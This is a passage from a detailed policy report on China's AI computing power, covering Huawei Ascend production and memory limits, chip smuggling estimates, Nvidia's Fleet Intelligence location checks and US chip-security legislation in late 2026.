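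The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated a lower figure for Huawei, 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. The Hudson Institute gives the underlying numbers as 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States. The B300, a stronger version of Nvidia's B200, does a little more than twice as much eight-bit arithmetic as an H200, so Huawei's range is very roughly equivalent to 150,000 to 400,000 H200s.

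Epoch AI's figure is more than twice the top of that range. It includes 750,000 chips that use cheaper memory instead of HBM, which may explain much of the difference. An estimate based only on HBM supply would leave those chips out.

### Converting 1.5 million Ascends into H200s

Epoch AI expresses Huawei's 2026 output as 880,000 H100 equivalents. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, so the figure is also 880,000 H200 equivalents. It can be reconstructed in three steps:

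1. Split the total by type. Epoch AI's median is 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the older 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT.
2. Divide each chip's peak speed by the H200's. Both 950 models perform 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for the H200. The 910C does not support the eight-bit format, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H200's 989 trillion.
3. Multiply each ratio by the number of chips and add the results.

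In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), Huawei's deputy chairman Eric Xu said that a 384-chip 910C system runs at 300 quadrillion operations a second, or about 781 trillion per chip. He also gave the speed of the 950 models.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Speed relative to an H200 | H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
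| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | about 880,000 |

The total scales with the number of chips, so two million in the same mix would equal about 1.17 million H200s. Performance per chip depends partly on the work. Eight-bit training would not make the 910C any faster, so each one would be worth only 0.39 of an H200, and the total would fall to about 710,000.

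The usable fraction is harder to estimate, because no chip runs at its peak speed for long. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that they had used 30 percent of peak while training a large Pangu model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s. If those runs were typical, the fraction for Ascend chips would be about three-quarters of that for Nvidia chips, and Huawei's 2026 output would match the usable computing power of about 660,000 H200s. The comparison is rough, because the two models had different designs and Huawei's engineers know its chips better than most customers do.

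For inference, a comparison by memory bandwidth gives a similar result. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes a second, the 910C has 3.2 and the 950DT has 4. The year's output has about as much total bandwidth as 800,000 H200s, which have 4.8 terabytes a second each.

By any of these measures, the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which Beijing was keeping out, would give Chinese companies at least two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

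### SMIC's processes and yield

American export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, so it has to expose each layer several times with older equipment. This is slower and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold advantage through 2030.

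Defects matter more on a large piece of silicon, or die, because it is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, the share of dies that work is

*Y* = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent, which makes *D* about 0.0026 per square millimetre. At that rate, 18 percent of dies of 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 35 percent of dies of 400 square millimetres.

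Those are roughly the die sizes of the 910C and the 950, which each contain two dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained through a shell company in 2024. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei probably made its dies smaller to get more working ones from each wafer.

Even at a 35 percent yield, SMIC should have enough wafers for the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate. One wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, of which 50 would work, so those chips would require about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's total advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Other customers use some of that capacity, and packaging ruins some chips, but those losses would have to be enormous before processors became the main constraint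 on production.

### Memory is the tightest limit

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American restriction of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them. At 16 gigabytes a stack and 128 gigabytes a chip, that would be enough for about 1.3 million 910Cs before any losses. Huawei used much of this memory in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

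CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022. Manufacturing problems leave only a fifth of its output usable, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese supplier can provide enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in 2026. Those chips equal about 121,000 Nvidia H200s in computing power, or one-seventh of the year's total.

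Smuggled HBM might be enough for another 80,000 of the 950DTs. Epoch AI got that figure by treating unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of smuggled HBM, and it calls the estimate speculative.

Huawei avoided part of the shortage by designing the 950PR around cheaper memory. Xu called it a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the kind used in phones and laptops. In an image said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT can make LPDDR in volume, so the 950PR lets Huawei sell hundreds of thousands more chips than its HBM supply would allow.

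The 950PR's cheaper memory limits what it does well. A model answers a question in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then produces the answer piece by piece (decode). Prefill is mostly arithmetic, while decode requires the chip to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei recommends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it recommends for decode and training.

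Once Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM is gone, its output may grow slowly for a while. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about one million H200 equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it makes from all sources in 2026. By 2030 it might make 12 to 18 million under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, though Epoch AI calls this a rough scenario.

### Software

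Most AI software already supports Nvidia's CUDA platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Bad software can waste much of what a chipmaker gains in hardware. SemiAnalysis found that changing the program that served a model on one Nvidia system raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (words or parts of words) a second per chip. Huawei promised to make most of CANN's code public by the end of 2025 so that outside developers could find and fix problems. The 950 also supports a style of programming closer to CUDA's.

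Export controls may help Huawei because companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to improve CANN. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA to CANN. Once a large customer has done this work, it can more easily buy Huawei chips again.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard Blackwell system joins 72 chips in one rack. Almost every other major Chinese vendor, including Sugon and Lenovo, showed a system built this way at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

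Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can in principle connect 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets over about 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin system that Nvidia planned for late 2026. Nvidia's system has 72 chips, so Huawei's would need 114 times as many. On Huawei's figures, each Nvidia chip would have about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend chip.

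Connecting so many chips makes the network harder to design. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's design groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the complete system. Data passes between distant chips through several shared links, which can become congested, so programmers have to assign work in a way that keeps the heaviest data exchanges between nearby chips.

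This arrangement suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store, and the messages between chips are small. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the network performs when thousands of distant chips communicate at once.

A larger system also needs more switches and optical parts, which use power and can fail. By widely published estimates, the CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, almost four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but has less than twice the computing power. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP, in an article published by The Korea Times, that Chinese companies can afford this because their electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the chips.

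The full Atlas 950 may not exist yet. Huawei showed a version with 1,024 chips in July 2026 and said in September that Atlas 950 systems were already in large-scale commercial use. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* points out that Huawei did not say how large those systems were.

### Which chips trained China's models

Chinese developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024, according to Epoch AI's earlier study. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared in January 2024. That month, the speech-technology company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, which it said it had trained on a Huawei-based cluster. Huawei has trained its Pangu models on Ascend chips. In January 2026, Zhipu, a Beijing AI company also known as Z.ai, released the image generator GLM-Image, which it said it had trained entirely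 on Ascend chips.

These examples show that Chinese chips can train large models, but they come mostly from companies' own statements, and several involve Huawei itself or models that were not China's strongest.

Companies use Chinese chips more widely for inference. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

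In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published evidence about how Chinese companies had trained their best models. He examined the publicly released weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they can retain traces of how developers set up training for a particular kind of chip. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* reports that DePue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models, among others. ChinaTalk puts the total at six leading models from the four companies.

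DePue's analysis does not prove that any company broke the American ban on exporting Blackwell chips to China. The weights do not record where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented the chips legally in Malaysia. A company might also have used Blackwell chips for only one stage of training. The method works only on models whose weights have been published.

Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, cited American intelligence in the summer of 2026 when he said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a model using thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called that kind of smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it.

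The November 2026 American restrictions on rented computing provided further evidence of dependence on Nvidia. They led Zhipu to postpone its GLM-5.5 model, possibly to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, a Reuters report in Korea JoongAng Daily. Zhipu had already trained a model on Ascend chips, so it should have had less trouble if they were an easy replacement.

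The restrictions may also change which chips companies use to train their next models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects a growing shortage of computing power, and the company will increasingly train its Qwen models on T-Head's chips. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027.

### What China's computing power consists of

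The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies rent 24 percent of their AI computing power abroad and get another 22 percent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The institute puts the total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, so the rented share would be about 1.1 million and the smuggled share about one million. The remaining 54 percent, or 2.5 million, comes from legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

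Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling covers an earlier period. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of these. (Fernholz credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips, which is hard to reconcile with this range unless it includes many weaker ones.)

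Epoch AI says its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled is roughly a third of China's computing power, a larger share than the Institute for Progress gives. But Epoch AI's total seems to leave out computing rented abroad. It describes the documented 300,000 as a quarter of what China got from legal purchases and domestic production, which implies 1.2 million from those two sources. Adding the smuggled 660,000 brings the total to about 1.9 million, of which about a third was smuggled.

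| Estimate | Total, in H100 equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | about 1.9 million (implied) | apparently not included | 660,000, or a third |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | more than a third | included, share not given here |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | 24 percent | 22 percent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million (implied) | about a fifth, or 1.2 million | included, share not given here |

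ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached its April figure of about 2.8 million by adding up chips from every source, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague's independent estimate of how much computing China's AI services needed also came to about 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the second estimate depends on the assumption that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000.

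ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress now nearly agree on the amount of rented computing power and differ mainly on the total. Rented chips matter more for the strongest models than their share of the total suggests, because they tend to be in larger clusters. When ChinaTalk counted only computing power suitable for training such models, the rented share rose to a third. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that a country's total computing power matters less than whether one company can bring enough chips together.

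None of these totals separates out Chinese chips, but Epoch AI's counts allow a rough estimate of Huawei's share. The 610,000 Ascend 910Cs Huawei had made by the end of 2025 and its entire output for 2026 come to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, or 30 percent of the Institute for Progress total. The true share was somewhat lower when the institute made its estimate, because Huawei had not yet made or installed all the 2026 chips. Other Chinese chipmakers would add perhaps a quarter of Huawei's amount. So probably about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies comes from Chinese chips, which a kill switch in Nvidia's chips would not affect.

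The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, with American-designed chips still providing about 65 percent, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. This would leave about 3.1 million for Chinese designs. Chinese companies would have to add well over a million of these in one year, which will be difficult unless they find more memory. The forecast also assumed that rented computing would grow to 2.8 million, but Washington restricted such rentals soon afterwards.

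### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei published a three-year plan in September 2025, and a year later it moved up part of the schedule. The table combines the two announcements with Epoch AI's figures for memory.

| Chip | Original date | Date as of September 2026 | Eight-bit operations a second, in trillions | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | in production | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
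| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 | 1,000 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2,000 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The 960DT would be the first Ascend to match the H200's arithmetic speed and would have twice its memory and bandwidth. The Institute for Progress had expected Huawei to reach that level in late 2027 at the earliest. If Huawei meets the new date, Chinese officials could soon argue that companies no longer need the H200, even for training.

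Nvidia's Rubin chip, due in late 2026, performs 35 quadrillion four-bit operations a second in training, almost nine times the 960DT's four quadrillion. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip until at least 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of processor circuits in its Ascend chips in 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding, but Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips in 2028.

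Launching the 960DT earlier does not by itself give China more computing power, because each one needs 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. The Chinese HBM that could supply 240,000 of those 950DTs would supply only 80,000 960DTs. Each 960DT is twice as fast, so the 80,000 would have a third less computing power in total than the 240,000, though they would be easier to use for large models. CXMT will have to expand quickly before Huawei can sell the 960DT in large numbers.

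### Subsidies and reserved buyers

The Chinese state supports the makers and buyers of domestic chips. Its third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in capital. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes further support for AI, including an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, subsidised computing and a national network for sharing data-center capacity. It also describes waste, such as officials allocating chips inefficiently among companies.

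Cheap electricity makes up for some of the Ascend's disadvantages. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. The discounts help most with systems like the CloudMatrix, which use more power to do the same work.

The procurement rule for state-funded data centers gives Chinese chipmakers customers that Nvidia can't serve. In the short term, though, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. It raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent because of component shortages, according to Inc. Russia. More guaranteed demand would therefore do little to increase its output in 2026, but the revenue helps pay for a research budget of more than $27 billion a year. Guaranteed demand also gives CXMT and SMIC more confidence that they can sell what their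 new factories produce.

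## November and December 2026: Nvidia's location checks and the bills before Congress

While H200s piled up in Hong Kong, American investigators were trying to find out how other Nvidia chips had reached China without a licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling.

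Nvidia responded by making some customers use monitoring software that it had introduced as optional. In Congress, supporters of location checks tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, four months after denying that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. It described an "opt-in, customer-installed" service that would help operators run their data centers efficiently. In the announcement, Nvidia repeated the denial and said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, but did not mention smuggling. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could show which country a chip was in, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

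The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. An operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server. According to a technical post by Nvidia, the agent records the chips' power use, temperature and workload, errors in their memory and connections, and the drivers and firmware they run. It sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says that customers log in there to see all their enrolled machines.

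Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machines, which would exclude a customer's models and files. Customers can check this claim because Nvidia has published the agent's source code, but they cannot check its firmware the same way. If thousands of chips ran near full power for weeks, Nvidia could still reasonably guess from the machine data that their owner was training a large model.

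The service also performs attestation, daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. A second Nvidia service checks each chip's signed report and returns a pass or fail. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the H20 and H200, the older Hopper chips that Beijing had been arguing about, but it cannot attest them. The hardware may not be the obstacle, because Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check has worked on the H100, which is also a Hopper chip.

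Nvidia's technical post does not state how accurately the service can locate a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the software estimates location partly from network delays, the method IAPS recommended in 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, a check could distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but could not tell neighbouring data centers apart.

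Nvidia made enrolment in Fleet Intelligence compulsory in stages. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia had also reportedly removed half the Asian companies on its list of approved buyers and told cloud providers to reserve at least 51 percent of their computing services for customers outside China.

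On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out AI accelerators, and most are much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS, the American export-control bureau, audits them. Nvidia would also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the chips were still there.

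Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, did not list the chips it covers, and did not say whether BIS would receive data outside an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* adds that Nvidia announced no penalty for companies that refuse.

It is also unclear how much Nvidia can see. The agent reports to Nvidia's cloud, but Tom's Hardware wrote in early November that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Both could be true if customers choose what to share. Nvidia's original announcement called the data "customer managed and customizable". A provider that has to prove its chips' location to an American auditor will have less choice about what to share.

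According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. xAI's Colossus data center alone had 230,000 Nvidia accelerators in June 2025, so the service covers a small share of the chips in use.

Fleet Intelligence cannot shut down a chip, because its software agent only reads data and cannot change the chip's settings or operation. When Nvidia introduced the software, Tom's Hardware noted that even if the company used it to find smuggled GPUs in China, it would be unable to switch them off. A smuggler could also remove the agent. The chip would then disappear from the dashboard, which might prompt an inspection, though a broken server or network would look the same.

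Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips, and customers take that seriously. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer defended optional software that works with the customer's knowledge and consent. Once the new requirement takes effect, a neocloud in Malaysia will still know about Fleet Intelligence, but it can refuse consent only by giving up its supply of Nvidia chips. The Chinese were therefore right to suspect that Nvidia might help Washington track chips after selling them. The requirement does not support the claim that the H20 already contained a tracking function, because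 Fleet Intelligence is separate software that reports nothing until an operator installs it.

### Huang's testimony on tracking

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports that he blamed "sources of leakages" in a "complicated and vast" supply chain. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chips leak out "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

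Some weeks earlier, Huang had said that Nvidia had studied everywhere Megaspeed deployed Nvidia GPUs and "counted every one". He told the senators that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of shipments and that Nvidia's general counsel had then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The Los Angeles Times dates that decision to the summer of 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

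Huang's prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as a technology for detecting and preventing diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. A year earlier, Nvidia had promoted the service as a way to spot overheating and failing parts. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported.

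Nvidia needed Megaspeed's permission to find its chips, and Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case went to the Justice Department. If the chips had been secretly reporting their locations to Nvidia, it would not have needed permission, and the agents would have had an easier job. This is some evidence against a hidden tracker, but it is not strong, because an intelligence agency with access to one might keep it from export investigators to protect the secret. It also has no bearing on a dormant off switch, which would not need to report anything.

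Huang had a legal reason to stress how little Nvidia could see. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under American export rules, Nvidia is responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips only if Nvidia has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. A company may not deliberately avoid finding out, and it must ask questions when it sees warning signs. A company that receives daily location reports from its customers' chips will find it harder to claim it didn't know. This may help explain why Nvidia was slow to offer tracking to counter smuggling.

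### The Chip Security Act and the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, partly in response to a congressional report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable. The committee's version was looser than the one Senator Cotton had introduced. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to reliably verify whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, including "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in Cotton's bill.

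The department could therefore choose inspections and leave the chips unchanged. The committee's version would permit but not require the tracking function that the CAC had complained about in 2025.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections give owners time to move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. A criminal case against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro suggests the problem is real. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set out non-working replica servers with the makers' labels and serial numbers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

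A signed, timed reply from a chip is harder to fake with a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective and not invasive, though the checks cannot follow chips through shipping and storage. The two suggest using them continuously and sending inspectors when a result looks odd. According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September 2026 that such checks were also the cheapest option.

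The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

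Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But his account became more plausible less than three weeks later, when Nvidia told foreign neoclouds to use a location tool for American audits. The association may still be right about reliability. Fleet Intelligence can help an honest customer show where its chips are, but the bill would require a mechanism that reliably reveals diversion even when owners try to hide it. The association also represents companies with less attestation experience than Nvidia.

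After Huang's admission, lawmakers in both parties tried to add chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Besides the Chip Security Act, they considered the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Lau and colleagues report that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported including chip restrictions in the final text.

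A former congressman argued against all three proposals in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he had voted to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. He expects new chip requirements to lead customers to look for other suppliers in the same way. The comparison is reasonable over a decade, but a cloud company in Malaysia trying to avoid location checks in 2026 would have struggled to buy enough of Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei could not meet demand even in China.

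As of 3 December Congress had not passed any of the three bills. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who saw as high as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Negotiators expected to release the final defense bill that month. If they leave out the Chip Security Act and Congress does not pass it separately, it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

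### Foster's plan for chips that must check a licence

The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a chip but not disable it if they found that someone had diverted it. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. Foster had described a similar aim to Reuters in May 2025.

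A location check only produces information, but whoever issued the operating licences could stop a chip from working by withholding its licence, which would be a form of the "remote shutdown" alleged in the CAC's statement.

The power Washington would gain depends on how often a chip would have to check. Foster has not published any bill text, so the cases in the table are hypothetical.

| When the chip checks its licence | Effect on a chip smuggled before its first use | Effect on a lawfully bought chip if the issuer withdraws permission |
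|---|---|---|
| Once, at installation | It does not start | None |
| At every start | It does not start | It runs until its next restart |
| At regular intervals | It does not start | It stops when the current licence expires |

A single check would work mainly against thieves and smugglers. Regular renewal, as in Petrie's 2024 design, would let the issuer shut down any chip covered by the rule by refusing to renew its permission. A check at each start falls between the two. A training run could continue for a while after Washington withdrew permission, but each chip would stop working at its next restart, and servers need to restart after repairs and some updates.

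A Chinese company that bought its chips legally would presumably receive a licence at first, but would still have to worry about losing it. Under a renewable licence, a policy change as sudden as those over the H20 in 2025 could affect chips the company had already paid for and installed.

Foster's plan shows that at least one influential American lawmaker wants chips to depend on official permission. His party will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which improves the bill's prospects, though Nvidia has opposed such built-in controls. The plan also counts against the CAC's claim in July 2025 that remote shutdown technology was already "mature", because more than fifteen months later the congressman who had probably inspired that claim was still proposing to make companies build the technology.

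### The November rule on overseas data centers

A location check cannot show who is using a chip, so an accelerator in Malaysia passes even if all the engineers using it are in Beijing. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

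The Commerce Department had tried to close this gap with an interim rule on 16 November, which took effect three days later, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). In certain cases, overseas data centers now need an American licence to provide computing power remotely to companies in China and other restricted places. Companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

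Rudometkin told Martin that he supported safeguards against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". His company's honest customers in Malaysia had already passed background checks and now faced additional compliance requirements.

Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the company also supported legislation to give the rules explicit authority under federal law. Its support for the legislation suggests that the department's existing power to regulate rented computing may be open to legal challenge.

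For a Chinese company that rents chips abroad, the November rule does some of what a kill switch would do, because a cloud provider can close a customer's account without any hidden feature in the chip. The Institute for Progress had estimated that Chinese companies rented 24 percent of their AI computing power abroad. But the CAC had accused Nvidia of endangering hardware that Chinese customers owned, and the rule gave Washington no new control over chips inside China.

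### The halt in H200 shipments and the Chinese response

On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Huang's eleven-day absence, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-center products, including the H200, to China. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-center computing in China, according to the Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026).

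Both governments had given Nvidia reasons to stop. Beijing was holding H200s at its border, and American lawmakers were attacking the Commerce Department for licensing them. Whatever Nvidia's main reason was, no H200s already running in China are known to have stopped working as a result.

China's Commerce Ministry said the new American rules undermined market rules and destabilized global semiconductor supply chains. The Global Times, a newspaper under the People's Daily, quoted Chinese experts who also complained about unreliable supply. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, said the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". He thought Chinese chips could already replace some foreign ones.

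Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute expected Chinese chips to take over first in inference, where Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many tasks. In June 2026, for example, Huawei and a provincial unit of China Mobile had tested an Ascend system for long prompts on a live telecom network. Training the next generation of models would be harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for months and companies would have to adapt their software. But Chen thought Nvidia would lose much of the advantage it gets from CUDA once developers had done that work.

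Chen also estimated that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months, which assumes that nobody will switch them off. The article does not mention backdoors or remote shutdown, although the H20 accusation would have suited its argument that American suppliers are unreliable. It appeared a week before Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement, so it is not evidence of how Beijing regards the new location checks.

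## How far fear of a remote shutdown sped up the switch to Chinese chips

In July 2025 the CAC warned about chips that foreigners might shut down remotely. By November 2026 Chinese analysts in the Global Times were complaining about American licences being granted and then withdrawn. Either worry is a reason to buy Chinese chips, and Beijing may also have wanted to help Huawei or put pressure on Washington. Officials rarely explained their decisions publicly, so the best evidence of their motives is which purchases they stopped, for whom and when.

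### Four explanations of Beijing's policy

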